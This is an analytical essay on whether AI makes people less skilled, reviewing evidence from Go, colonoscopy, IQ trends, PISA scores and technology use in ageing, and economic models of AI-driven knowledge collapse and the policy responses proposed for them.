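Professional players of Go, an ancient board game, improved after machines overtook them. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and soon afterwards players could train with programs stronger than any human. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves professionals played between 1950 and 2021. It used a strong program to estimate how good each move was compared with the program's own choice.

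The quality of human moves had changed little for decades, then rose after the new programs appeared. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these were better than earlier novelties. Players were not randomly assigned to train with AI, and some of the gain may have come from memorising the programs' favourite openings. But the timing is hard to explain without the programs, and the players chose their own moves in these games, so the gain was in unaided performance.

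Several things about Go made this outcome likely. Professionals may not use a program during a serious game, so their income depends on playing well without help. They can work out a move, compare it with the program's choice, and quickly find out when they were wrong. A doctor using AI sees its mark while she is still searching, so she often has no answer of her own to compare with it. On a day without AI, nobody tells her what she missed, and no hospital pays her extra for the adenomas she finds.

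Most office work is more like colonoscopy than Go in these respects. An employer who wants a contract or a program usually doesn't care whether the worker could have produced it alone. So the improvement in Go is good evidence that people can learn from machines that outperform them, but a poor guide to what will happen at work.

### How to settle the question

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for periods with and without AI, in random order. A convincing trial would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for at least a year. Every few months, they would all look for adenomas without AI in the same set of recorded colonoscopies, so changes in the patients couldn't explain changes in the results. Recordings can't test how well a doctor handles the camera, so the researchers would also need to compare real colonoscopies done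 without AI and record how long each inspection took.

The researchers would then take AI away from the doctors who had used it and keep testing them. If their performance recovered within days, the problem was probably habit or attention. If recovery took months of practice, they had probably lost skill. The trial would need far more than 19 doctors, because doctors differ so much that a few unusual ones could decide the result.

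Hospitals might object to denying patients AI for a year. But Budzyń and colleagues point out in their reply that many studies of ordinary practice have found no benefit from AI in colonoscopy, so it isn't clear that those patients would be worse off. Recruiting doctors may be harder. METR struggled to find developers willing to do half their work without AI, and those who refuse are probably the most likely to have become dependent on it.

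## Is human intelligence declining, and are machines the cause?

A trial with a few dozen doctors can show how a machine affects one skill, but not whether whole populations are losing general cognitive ability, which is what people usually mean when they ask if AI is making us stupid. Armies, schools and psychologists, however, have tested huge numbers of people since long before computers were common. Their records are fairly good evidence of whether and when scores have fallen, and much weaker evidence of why.

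### A century of rising scores

Scores on intelligence tests rose for most of the twentieth century. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men, cites two large meta-analyses that estimated the rise at about three IQ points a decade. Few people noticed at the time because test publishers regularly reset the average to 100. The rise shows up only when different generations take the same test.

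IQ gains were about twice as large on tests of fluid intelligence, such as finding the missing shape in a pattern, as on tests of crystallised intelligence, such as vocabulary (*Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, a study of Austrian test results, summarises this research). Researchers have credited better food, health care and schooling, among other things. Some have also suggested exposure to technology, which would make machines a cause of the rise.

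The rise in scores is too large to be a rise in intelligence alone. Three points a decade for eighty years comes to 24 points, so the average adult of the 1940s would score about 76 by today's standards. That is not far above 70, the rough level at which psychologists start to consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability. Yet that adult could run a farm or a household and follow the war news on the radio. The tests must partly measure something else, such as familiarity with abstract puzzles, which schools and office jobs teach. If so, falling scores don't necessarily mean that people think less well.

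### What Norwegian brothers rule out

Scores have since fallen in several countries. The Danish study cites a review that found declines in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012.

The most informative evidence comes from Norway, where young men took an intelligence test at 18 or 19 when assessed for compulsory military service. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) uses the scores of men born between 1962 and 1991. Scores rose until about the 1975 birth year and then fell. News reports put the fall at about seven points a generation, but the data cover only sixteen birth years of decline, roughly half a generation.

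Scores may have fallen because the mix of families having children changed. Dutton and Lynn proposed this for Finland, where scores fell after 1997, according to *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, a review of research on conscripts. They argued that less able people were having more children, who inherited lower ability. Immigration could also lower the average by changing which families are in the sample.

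Comparing brothers tests these explanations. After the turning point, later-born brothers scored lower on average than their older brothers, whereas before it they had scored higher. Brothers have the same parents, so the decline can't have happened only because low-scoring families were having more sons. Being a younger brother tends to lower scores slightly in any period, so it can't explain why the pattern reversed.

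So neither genes nor immigration can explain much of the Norwegian decline. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, a summary for general readers, also found no sign of less able men having more children. But comparing brothers doesn't rule out anything that could change between one brother's childhood and the next, such as schools, television, computer games or how seriously conscripts took the test. Bratsberg and Rogeberg say their analysis doesn't identify the cause.

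Chatbots can't be the cause, because the youngest of these men took the test around 2010 and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Older machines might be the cause. Norwegian conscripts' arithmetic and vocabulary scores dropped sharply from the mid-1990s, and the review of Nordic research reports that Storsve and colleagues blamed social and technological change, including reliance on digital tools for calculation. On this account, the conscripts had lost practice at arithmetic, as the Canadian students who added more slowly may have, but their ability to reason had not changed.

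Storsve and colleagues explained the vocabulary results by saying that the test had become outdated. A young man who has never heard a word that was common in his grandfather's day will get it wrong however able he is. The review also mentions a recent Norwegian study that attributes changes in scores more to shifts in the test and to people specialising in different abilities.

### Scores that moved in different directions

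The largest recent American study, *Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample* (Dworak, Revelle and Condon, 2023), also found mixed changes among about 394,000 adults who took a free online test between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell on verbal reasoning, on matrix reasoning (completing a pattern of shapes) and on continuing series of letters and numbers. They rose on a spatial test in which people pictured objects being rotated. The falls were steepest among people aged 18 to 22 and those with less education.

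The study has a serious weakness because its participants chose to take the test. People who did online tests for fun in 2006, before most people had a smartphone, probably differed from those who did so in 2018. Dworak and colleagues adjusted for age, education and sex, but not for curiosity or patience. Participants also had nothing to gain from trying hard. However, if later participants had simply been more careless, their spatial scores should have fallen too. A change in what people practise better explains why some scores fell while spatial scores rose, and video games are an obvious candidate for the gain.

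According to *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*, a paper on a widely used adult intelligence test, Dworak and colleagues stressed that higher scores don't mean a generation is smarter in practice. The same caution applies to lower scores.

Results from Austria are consistent with this. In tests taken between 2005 and 2018, average scores were still rising, but people who did well on one kind of test were less likely than before to do well on the others. This suggests that people were becoming more specialised. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence*, a study of about 200 Austrian Air Force pilots and air traffic controllers, found that verbal fluency improved between 1992 and 2016 while scores on verbal analogies fell by 0.3 points a year. Pilots and controllers are a small and highly selected group, so this is weak evidence about Austrians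 in general.

In the American and Austrian results, people seem to be getting better at some things and worse at others. If machines were weakening one general ability, scores on most kinds of test should fall together.

### Schoolchildren and adults

School tests show a clearer decline. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports that average scores in OECD countries were the lowest on record in all three subjects. Reading scores had fallen by 14 points since 2022 and mathematics scores by 9, while science scores had not changed. The OECD estimates that a 15-year-old typically gains about 20 points in a year of schooling, though this varies a lot between countries.

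Reading scores peaked around 2012 and science scores in 2009, while mathematics held steady from 2003 to 2018 and then dropped sharply. Since 2022, reading scores have fallen by 20 points among pupils from well-off families and by 4 among disadvantaged pupils.

Pupils take the PISA test on a computer but can't consult a chatbot, so it measures what they can do unaided with skills they learned mostly at school. It doesn't measure general cognitive ability, though those skills are related to it.

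The OECD also tests adults aged 16 to 65. Its report *Do Adults Have the Skills They Need to Thrive in a Changing World?* (2024) compared results from 2022–23 with those from about a decade earlier. Average literacy improved only in Denmark and Finland and stayed level or fell elsewhere. Numeracy improved in eight countries.

Denmark and Finland lead the table even though their teenagers' PISA reading scores fell between 2015 and 2025, by about 39 points in Denmark and 55 in Finland. Adults' scores can rise for years while schoolchildren's fall. Most adults in the survey left school before the decline began, and as older people with less schooling passed 65, better-educated people replaced them in the sample. The adult average may then fall as those schoolchildren grow up.

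### What the dates show

Most of these declines began too early for chatbots to have started them. The Norwegian data end around 2010 and the American data in 2018. Interviewers for the adult survey began work before ChatGPT existed and finished within a year of its release. Pupils sat the 2022 PISA tests before the release, so chatbots cannot have caused any decline up to that point.

The most recent fall in PISA scores is different because part of it coincided with the spread of chatbots. Since 2015, reading has fallen by 28 points and mathematics by 22, according to The Indian Express' *Math and reading scores fall to record lows*. Subtracting the falls since 2022 shows that half the reading loss and more than half the mathematics loss came before chatbots. But the other half of the reading loss came in only three years, and by 2025, 46% of pupils in OECD countries were using chatbots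 at least weekly to help them learn (OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*).

Chatbots could therefore have made the fall in reading scores worse, but two facts suggest that they aren't the main cause. Reading scores were already falling at an increasing rate, by about 3 points between 2015 and 2018 and about 11 between 2018 and 2022, so some of the drop since then is probably the same trend continuing. Science scores also held steady after 2022, although a chatbot can do science homework as easily as it can summarise a novel. Neither fact is conclusive, because chatbots might damage reading more than science.

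### Other explanations

The OECD found that changes in the mix of pupils do not explain the large fall in PISA reading scores. PISA averages also depend on which countries they include. *Teen reading slumps to worst this century* (Thomas, 2026) gives an average reading score of 466 for 2025, while the OECD gives 461, probably because the two figures cover different countries. Both show a large fall over time.

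Pupils may also be trying less hard, since PISA has no effect on their marks. In most countries, they reported less effort in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022. The share of "hasty readers", who give fast but wrong answers to simple statements at the start of the test, nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, to about one in ten.

Other checks suggest that boredom and tiredness aren't the main cause. The OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* compared pupils who took the reading test in the first hour, when they were fresh, with those who took it in the second. In most cases, scores fell more among the first-hour pupils. It also looked for pupils who ticked the same box for contradictory statements, such as agreeing both that they are lonely at school and that they make friends easily there. Slightly fewer did so in 2025 than before. Low effort probably explains some of the fall in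 scores, since a pupil can pay attention to a questionnaire and still skim a long text, but these checks make it hard to attribute most of the fall to low effort.

Changes in reading habits fit the details better. Between 2018 and 2025, scores fell most sharply on tasks with longer texts. Up to 2022, pupils mostly kept the ability to find a single fact in a passage but got worse at evaluating what they read and combining information from different places. A person who read mostly short messages and posts would lose these skills or never acquire them. Pupils had also been reading less for pleasure since at least 2009. But people who find reading difficult also read less for pleasure, so weaker reading skills are probably part of the reason pupils read less.

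If machines are contributing to a decline, they are most likely doing so through screens. The proportion of pupils using social media for over an hour a day rose by nearly six percentage points between 2022 and 2025, according to the OECD's *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026). Pupils who used devices for learning at school did better in science, up to about five hours a day, while those who used them for fun in class did much worse. But some pupils may play on their phones because they can't follow the lesson. Pupils who had been taught to judge AI answers also did better, but schools that teach this are probably better at teaching other things too.

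Schooling has got worse in some ways. Teachers reported spending 16% of class time keeping order in 2024, up from 13% in 2018, an increase of less than two minutes per hour. The share of fourth-grade pupils absent at least once every other week rose from 10.7% in 2019 to 14.8% in 2023. The pandemic presumably did harm, but the length of school closures doesn't predict the damage. Sweden kept its schools open in spring 2020 and its reading scores later fell by 21 points, while Costa Rica closed its schools for about 20 weeks and saw no significant change.

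The OECD concludes that many small causes added up, which is plausible but hard to disprove. The evidence that chatbots are not the main cause is much stronger than the evidence for any alternative explanation.

### Do basic abilities resist change?

Even if chatbots didn't cause the declines so far, they might cause one later. In *Is AI making us stupid?*, the psychologists Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) argue that AI is more likely to damage skills and knowledge than basic cognitive abilities, such as working memory and the ability to focus on one thing and ignore others. They think that people who hand a task over completely will fail to learn how to do it or gradually lose the skill.

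Their evidence about skills comes mainly from the Turkish mathematics trial, which is strong evidence about learning, and the Polish colonoscopy study, which is weak evidence about losing a skill. On knowledge, they describe an experiment by Melumad and Yun (2025), in which people learned about a topic from either a Google search or an AI's answer and then wrote advice for a friend. Those who used AI spent less time learning, learned less, and wrote shorter, less distinctive advice that raters found less helpful. Google users had to open several pages and work out how the information fitted together, while the AI did this for the others.

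Cash and colleagues base their case that basic abilities are resilient largely on research showing that brain training improves the practised task and little else. They add that when training does help, it seems to let people use their mental resources more efficiently without giving them more. They take this as a sign that the abilities are hard to change.

The Flynn effect is a problem for this argument. Scores on tests of abstract reasoning rose by several points a decade, and comparisons of Norwegian brothers show that something in the environment can raise or lower scores within a few years. If those scores measure basic abilities, then basic abilities do change, even though a few weeks of brain training can't change them. If the scores mostly reflect familiarity with a certain kind of puzzle, then basic abilities may be as stable as Cash and colleagues think, but psychologists can't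 easily check, because the tests don't measure those abilities separately from that familiarity. The second possibility seems likelier, because the historical scores are implausible as measures of basic ability and scores on different kinds of test have changed so differently.

If practice can make people use their working memory more efficiently, a lack of practice might make them use it less efficiently. They could then lose track of an argument halfway through, even if their capacity had not changed.

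Cash and colleagues recognise some of these limits. They note that schooling is associated with modest changes in basic abilities, and leave open whether decades of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, could have a similar effect. Their argument is therefore reasonably convincing for a forty-year-old who has used a chatbot for three years, but much less so for a six-year-old who will use one throughout her education.

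Even if they are right, this is only partly reassuring, because most of what people call intelligence in daily life depends on knowing things, and a good working memory can't make up for missing knowledge. Ordinary intelligence tests also include vocabulary and arithmetic, so heavy use of AI could lower IQ scores without changing basic abilities.

### Technology and ageing

Research on older people seems to show the opposite of decline. Benge and Scullin (2025), in *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging*, tested whether a lifetime of using digital devices damages the mind, an idea known as "digital dementia", or helps people keep their abilities. They combined 57 studies of 411,430 adults, with an average age of about 69 at the start. The studies recorded general use of digital technology and either a test of mental ability or a diagnosis of dementia.

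People who used digital technology had 58% lower odds of cognitive impairment. If 20 in 100 non-users were impaired, for example, about 10 in 100 users would be. In studies that followed people over time, users' rate of cognitive decline was 26% lower. Both results held after adjusting for factors such as income, education and health, and when Benge and Scullin looked only at the best studies.

These findings don't show that technology protects the mind, because cognitive decline also makes technology harder to use. A woman of 72 in the early stages of dementia may find her new phone confusing and go back to her landline. A survey would then record her as a non-user with a poor memory, although her memory problems came first. Dementia often develops over a decade or more before diagnosis, and the studies that followed people lasted about six years on average, so many participants may already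 have been declining when researchers first asked about their computer use. The link was weaker in studies that tracked decline over time, as one would expect if reverse causation accounted for part of it, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Benge and Scullin call for more research on whether technology use affects cognition or the reverse.

Reverse causation can make technology look more beneficial than it is, but it would have to be very strong to hide serious harm. The results are therefore decent evidence against digital dementia in this generation. People now in their seventies learned to read, calculate and find their way without computers. Many of them first used one in middle age, when learning to use it took a lot of mental effort. A chatbot takes much less effort to use than a 1990s computer did, and today's children are starting to use chatbots before they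 have learned the skills that chatbots can replace.

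## When does giving up a skill pay, and when does it harm others?

Even when people do lose a skill to machines, the loss may be worthwhile. Almost no one in a rich country can make their own clothes, and few people miss being able to. A dentist who spun, wove and sewed all her own clothes would be poorer than her colleagues and have worse clothes.

The economic reason is comparative advantage, the principle that people gain by specialising in the work for which they give up the least other work. Suppose the dentist earns $100 an hour and can sew a shirt in five hours, while a tailor who earns $15 an hour takes eight. Although she sews faster, a shirt costs her $500 in lost earnings and costs him only $120, so she should buy his and let her sewing skill lapse. Ide (2025) explains in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* that economic models of automation commonly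 use the same principle to assign tasks to people and machines. It can therefore make sense to hand a task to an AI system that does it slightly worse than you would.

Depending on tailors does the dentist little harm, because she can see whether a shirt fits and can go to another shop if it doesn't. It doesn't harm anyone else either, because tailors keep sewing and teach other people to sew. But when a whole profession hands a task to software, there may be nobody left who practises it.

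### What it costs to keep a skill

Skills improve with practice and fade over time, so keeping one at the same level takes regular effort. Whether that effort is worthwhile depends on how useful the skill still is once a machine does most of the work.

Suppose a translator uses an AI system to translate 100 medical leaflets a month, and it makes a serious mistake in two of them. If she keeps up her skill, she catches both mistakes and saves $80 on each in refunds and corrections, or $160 a month. But to keep up her skill she has to translate some leaflets by hand, which costs her $200 a month in lost time. She is therefore $40 a month better off if she lets the skill lapse.

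Now suppose that each catch also spares the patients who read the leaflet $40 worth of trouble. Her skill is then worth $240 a month to society, which is $40 more than it costs. She will still let it lapse, because the patients' share of the benefit never reaches her. The result changes with the machine's error rate:

| Mistakes per 100 leaflets | Worth to her | Worth to society | What she does | What is best for society |
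|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80 | $120 | Lets the skill lapse | Letting it lapse |
| 2 | $160 | $240 | Lets the skill lapse | Keeping it |
| 3 | $240 | $360 | Keeps the skill | Keeping it |

Her choice to drop the skill harms society only when the machine makes between about 1.7 and 2.5 mistakes per 100 leaflets. If it makes more, she would keep the skill out of self-interest, and if it makes fewer, everyone gains when she drops it. Progress in AI can therefore create a conflict between her interests and society's and later remove it, provided that the remaining mistakes don't become more serious, as they can in aviation.

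The conflict is easy to solve if somebody represents the patients. A hospital that orders the leaflets could pay the translator an extra $60 a month to keep up her skill, and both sides would gain. If the leaflets instead go on the internet, where thousands of strangers each lose a few cents, nobody will organise the payment.

The example assumes that she catches every mistake, but people are bad at watching for rare faults, as Bainbridge pointed out about plant operators. If the translator caught only half of them, her skill would be worth $120 a month to society, and practising it would be a waste of money. She may also need the skill again. If relearning it would cost $3,000, she would need more than six years to recover that from the $40 a month she saves by giving it up. She should keep practising if she expects the system to disappear, or to become much more expensive, before then.

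### What one person's learning does for other people

Other people also benefit from the learning itself, not only from the mistakes it catches. Economists call this benefit, which the learner ignores when deciding how much to learn, a *learning externality*. A programmer who works out the cause of a rare fault gains mostly by fixing her own system. If she then explains it on Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions, thousands of others may save an afternoon each, though she gets little for explaining it.

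*Cognitive Debt* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats a skilled population as a public good, like clean air. Skilled people can check what AI produces, correct errors in shared knowledge and train the next generation, which benefits everyone, skilled or not. When someone gives up practice, the harm to others is the value of that practice to society minus its value to that person. For the translator, that harm is $80 for each month of practice given up.

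The same paper describes an arms race. If a translator's rivals use AI to deliver twice as much work, clients come to expect that much, and she has to use AI just as heavily to keep them. All the translators might prefer to use it less, but whoever cut back first would lose clients.

### A model of collapsing knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of the effects the learning externality could have over many generations. The working paper had not yet been peer reviewed, but it attracted a lot of attention, partly because Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics.

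In the model, each person lives for one period and makes a decision, such as how to invest her savings. She needs general knowledge, such as how shares and bonds behave, and context-specific knowledge, such as when she will need the money. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. Knowing that she will need her money in two years doesn't help an investor who doesn't know that shares can halve in value within that time.

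Studying gives her both at once. A finance course teaches her about markets and makes her think about her own plans. A little of what she learns about markets also reaches the rest of her community, and the next generation starts from the community's shared knowledge.

An AI agent replaces only one of these. It takes her circumstances into account and tells her which investments suit them, but in the basic model it adds nothing to what the community knows about markets. Her expected benefit is:

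benefit = a × P(X) + b × P(X) × P(Y) − cost of effort

Here X is how precise the community's general knowledge is, and Y is how precisely she knows her own circumstances. P is the chance that a judgement based on knowledge that precise is close enough to be useful. The number a is the value of general knowledge alone, b is the extra value of having both kinds, and they add up to 1. Her knowledge of her own circumstances has three sources:

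Y = what she knew already + what her effort adds + A

where A is the accuracy of the AI agent's advice. The agent reduces her reason to study because extra precision helps less and less. With Y at 1, she has a 68% chance of judging her circumstances closely enough, and one more unit of precision raises it to 84%. If the agent has already brought Y up to 4, the chance is 95%, and one more unit raises it only to 97%. She has much less to gain from studying, so she studies less.

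General knowledge has the opposite effect. The more the community knows, the more she gains from studying, because P(X) multiplies the value of knowing her own circumstances. Her own contribution to the community's knowledge is too small to change her result, so she ignores it. People in the model therefore study less than would be best for everyone even before AI arrives.

The community's general knowledge then changes from one period to the next according to this rule:

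1 / X(next) = 1 / (X + K) + D

K is what everyone's effort adds to the shared stock, and D is how much the world changes, for example because new diseases or new kinds of investment appear. Suppose, using invented numbers, that X is 5 and D is 0.05. If nobody studies, X falls to 4 in the next period, then to 3.3, then 2.9, and keeps falling. Effort has to add about 1.7 every period to hold X at 5. The AI agent's accuracy affects X only indirectly, by reducing effort and therefore K.

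### When knowledge collapses

Whether the shared stock can collapse depends on how strongly people's effort responds to its reward, which economists call the elasticity of effort. If the reward for studying falls by 10%, people study about 10% less at an elasticity of 1 and about a third less at an elasticity of 4. Acemoglu and colleagues show that collapse can feed on itself if the elasticity is above 4.

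The threshold of 4 comes from comparing effort with the loss of knowledge when general knowledge, X, is close to zero. P(X) is then roughly proportional to the square root of X, and so is the reward for effort. With an elasticity of 4, effort is proportional to the fourth power of that square root, which is X squared. The knowledge that a changing world makes obsolete in each period is also proportional to X squared. If the elasticity is below 4, effort more than replaces this loss and a small stock of knowledge grows. If it is above 4, effort replaces too little of the loss and a small stock shrinks to nothing.

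An elasticity above 4 creates a tipping point in general knowledge. A community that starts above it settles at a high level, while one that starts below it has so little to build on that studying is hardly worthwhile, so its knowledge dwindles. As the AI agent becomes more accurate, the high level falls and the tipping point rises until the two meet at a critical accuracy. Above that accuracy, general knowledge eventually disappears however much the community had at the start. A small improvement in the agent could therefore change the long-run outcome from plenty of knowledge to none.

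Below 4 there is no tipping point, but the community still ends up with less general knowledge as the agent becomes more accurate. The benefit to the average person first rises with accuracy and then falls, approaching zero as the agent nears perfection, because nobody has any reason to study. The paper's abstract stresses highly elastic effort, which the sudden collapse requires but the slower decline does not.

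The model has no dates, and Acemoglu and colleagues didn't fit it to data, so we can't use it to estimate how long a decline would take or how much knowledge AI has eroded so far.

### Should AI be less accurate than it could be?

Since people are best off when the agent's advice is moderately accurate, Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator limit its accuracy by adding random errors, which economists call *garbling*. In the version of their model with a tipping point, the best policy is to block the advice at first, so that people study and rebuild the shared stock of knowledge. Once the stock is safely above the tipping point, the regulator allows advice up to the best level of accuracy.

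*Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary by the Stone Center, the research centre that published the paper, says a two-phase policy is necessary "in general". This is stronger than the paper's conclusion that the ban is unnecessary if general knowledge is already high enough. It may well be high enough today, a few years after chatbots became popular.

The proposal has another weakness even if the model is right. Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by their average benefit over an endless future, so losses during a temporary ban don't count. But people living through the ban would get worse advice, and in medicine some would presumably die as a result.

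A regulator would also find it hard to set AI accuracy at the best level. For very large communities with a tipping point, the best accuracy is more than 80% of the accuracy that causes collapse, so a regulator who overshot it by a quarter would cause the collapse the policy was meant to prevent. Because nobody knows where either level is, a cautious regulator would have to set the limit well below the estimated best level and give up more of AI's benefit.

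The practical objections are stronger. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that no company has an incentive to make its product worse, and that one that did so alone would lose customers to its rivals. Limiting all of them would take an international agreement, which would be hard to enforce and would probably meet resistance from countries leading in AI. Regulators would also struggle to define accuracy, because the same system can be very good at tax law and poor at tropical medicine. Kallel and El Louadi think that rules for particular professions, or warnings like those on medicine packets, are more realistic.

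Improving the way people share knowledge looks like a better policy. In the model, larger and better-connected communities always make people better off, because each person's learning reaches more people, who then have more reason to learn. Public forums, professional networks and open archives all help, without anyone having to receive bad advice. But in very large communities, the accuracy of advice they can withstand rises only with the logarithm of their size, so growing from a million people to a billion raises it by only about half.

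AI can also pool knowledge badly. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, modelled an AI system that learns from people's beliefs and influences them in turn. In the model, if the system updates too quickly, no way of training it improves learning across a wide range of situations. Local systems trained on nearby people or a particular topic do reliably improve learning, and replacing them with a single global system makes it worse in at least one respect. This suggests that a specialist forum is a safer way to share knowledge than one chatbot that everyone consults.

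### Is the evidence consistent with the model?

The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow. Kallel and El Louadi cite research by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that activity there fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar platforms where people had less access to ChatGPT. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite research showing that people read and write fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

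These findings show that people share less in public, but not that they learn less. Programmers may now ask their questions in private chats and company documents, where researchers can't see them. Many of the missing questions may also have been routine ones that others had already answered, so losing them would remove little shared knowledge.

Nobody has measured the elasticity on which the sudden collapse depends. The experiments on fractions and mathematics homework show that effort falls when a chatbot supplies the answers, but they don't measure how much effort changes with the reward. Most estimates of how strongly individual workers' hours respond to pay are below 1, far less than 4. Effort at learning may be more elastic than working hours, because an employer is more likely to notice a worker leaving early than failing to read the manual. Still, 4 is high, and I would want direct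 evidence before believing that learning in general responds so strongly.

Kallel and El Louadi argue that elasticity probably varies between fields, because doctors, lawyers and engineers have licences, reputations and legal liability to protect. Acemoglu and colleagues agree about medicine, where compulsory years of training set a minimum level of effort. Under the model, a collapse therefore looks more likely in fields without exams or licences, such as cooking or personal finance, where amateurs learn by choice and stop when they no longer need to.

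Kallel and El Louadi also suggest testing whether AI advice gets worse in fields where people have stopped sharing knowledge. This would be a good test of their own simplified version of the model, in which AI depends on the shared stock of knowledge. But a finding that the advice had stayed accurate would not refute the basic model of Acemoglu and colleagues. In that model, the AI agent's accuracy about people's circumstances stays the same, and its advice becomes useless because people no longer have the general knowledge to apply it.

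### Can people use advice they don't understand?

The assumption that advice is useless without general knowledge matters more than the elasticity and is easier to doubt. A patient who knows nothing about bacteria can still take the right antibiotic if a doctor prescribes it. An AI agent that recommends an investment has already combined facts about the investor with facts about markets, so she can use the advice without knowing that shares can halve in value.

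Acemoglu and colleagues have a partial answer. AI systems get much of their general knowledge from people, so if people stop working out how markets or diseases behave, the AI has nothing new to learn from, and its advice will go out of date as the world changes. On this account, the investor can manage without general knowledge as long as somebody else keeps producing it. The worry is much less serious if a few specialists can maintain the supply, as tailors do for clothes.

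### Grandmothers and older experts

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is identical and lives for a single period. Real societies have knowledgeable older people who teach because they care about their children, apprentices or reputation. AI advice doesn't reduce their reason to teach, because they don't teach to improve their own decisions. She borrows the idea from anthropologists, who think that grandmothers' help with feeding and raising children explains why humans live so long. In every population they studied, about a third of adult women were past childbearing age.

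Robbins is right that a steady supply of knowledge from older people would prevent the model's worst outcome, in which the shared stock of knowledge falls to zero, but it would not prevent a decline. In the invented example, if older experts added 0.2 to the stock in each period and nobody else studied, the stock would fall from 5 and settle at about 1.9. Acemoglu and colleagues had already shown something similar in an extension of their model, where machines add a constant amount of knowledge. In that extension, more accurate AI advice still leaves society with less general knowledge than it would otherwise have.

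Her objection also has the timing problem that Bainbridge saw in automated plants. The older experts of 2060 will have used AI as beginners, and if they learned less when they were young, they will have less to teach. The grandmothers can therefore protect shared knowledge for only a few decades unless young people keep learning.

Robbins also proposes employing today's older experts to check AI output over long periods and turn the errors they find into better standards and training data. This is more appealing than deliberately making the advice worse, because it improves the AI while paying people to use their skill. It would be most useful if younger people worked alongside the experts.

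### Knowledge that machines produce

Kallel and El Louadi think the weakest assumption is that AI doesn't produce general knowledge. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicted protein structures that biologists everywhere can now use. AI can also help people share what they know, for example by turning a doctor's notes on an unusual case into an article. If machines add enough, shared knowledge could grow while people study less.

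Acemoglu and colleagues consider both possibilities. When they let AI improve the pooling of knowledge, the decline continues unless the improvement is very strong. When they let machines produce knowledge of their own, the stock of knowledge no longer falls to zero, but it still falls as advice gets more accurate. This second version assumes that the amount of knowledge machines produce stays fixed while their advice improves. Progress in AI will probably raise both, since a system that reasons better about one patient can probably reason better about diseases. This makes the second version too pessimistic, though nobody knows by how much.

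Machines are best at producing reliable knowledge where errors are easy to detect. Acemoglu and colleagues give the examples of games and formal mathematical proofs, where a computer can check results. In most other fields, checking takes time or human judgement. They also cite research in which AI models trained repeatedly on their own output got worse. Chemistry and mathematics may therefore do well even if people learn less, while fields such as teaching, management and law may still depend on what people learn from practice.

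### Do other models reach the same conclusion?

Researchers of cultural evolution have long known a similar problem, called Rogers' paradox. Copying other people is easier than learning for yourself, but what you copy may be out of date. As more people copy, fewer learn anything new, and copying becomes less useful until copiers do no better than learners. The ability to copy can therefore leave a population no better off than if everyone had learned for themselves.

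*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues, who added an AI system that learns from the population's average. The paradox remained, but it disappeared when people could notice that the AI's answer had failed and then work out a better one themselves. This works only if people can still recognise a failure and still know how to learn. The paper also mentions a model by Baumann and colleagues in which the benefit of AI falls as more people use it, and people can end up worse off than before AI existed.

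Jolakoski and colleagues modelled how AI and human ability might change together. In their model, people have two abilities, reasoning about new problems and accumulated knowledge, and each supports the other. The AI's capability grows quickly, up to a limit that depends partly on human ability. It also changes how well each human ability sustains itself and supports the other.

The results of Jolakoski and colleagues' model depend on how they assume AI affects people. In one case, AI weakens reasoning directly but also helps people turn reasoning into lasting knowledge. If the help is smaller than the harm, both reasoning and knowledge decline. If the help is 1 to 1.9 times as large as the harm, knowledge rises but reasoning falls, and if it is larger still, both rise. In another case, AI makes reasoning contribute much less to knowledge, and beyond a tipping point human ability no longer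 settles at a stable level. As the tipping point approaches, people recover more and more slowly from any setback.

Jolakoski and colleagues say they did not fit these effects to data, because no long-term record of people using AI exists, and that they ignored differences between people. The model therefore can't predict whether AI will make people more or less able. Its most useful result is that knowledge could rise while reasoning falls, so researchers who test only what people know might miss a decline.

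### Who teaches the beginners?

Shared knowledge also passes from person to person at work, and AI could interrupt this even if everyone tried as hard as ever. Much of an expert's knowledge is *tacit*, meaning that she can use it but can't fully explain it. A junior banker learns to spot a suspicious set of accounts by working next to someone who is good at it. He has no money to pay for this training and can't easily borrow it, because a bank can't seize his expertise if he fails to repay. Instead, he does long hours of routine work in exchange for the training.

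Automation makes that routine work less valuable to the expert. In Ide's model, each beginner works for one expert and later becomes exactly as skilled as that expert was. If there are equal numbers of beginners and experts, and each project needs four beginners, only the best quarter of experts will hire beginners, because the others can't make a profit at the wages they would have to pay. If machines take over half of the beginners' work, each project needs only two beginners, so the best half of experts can hire them.

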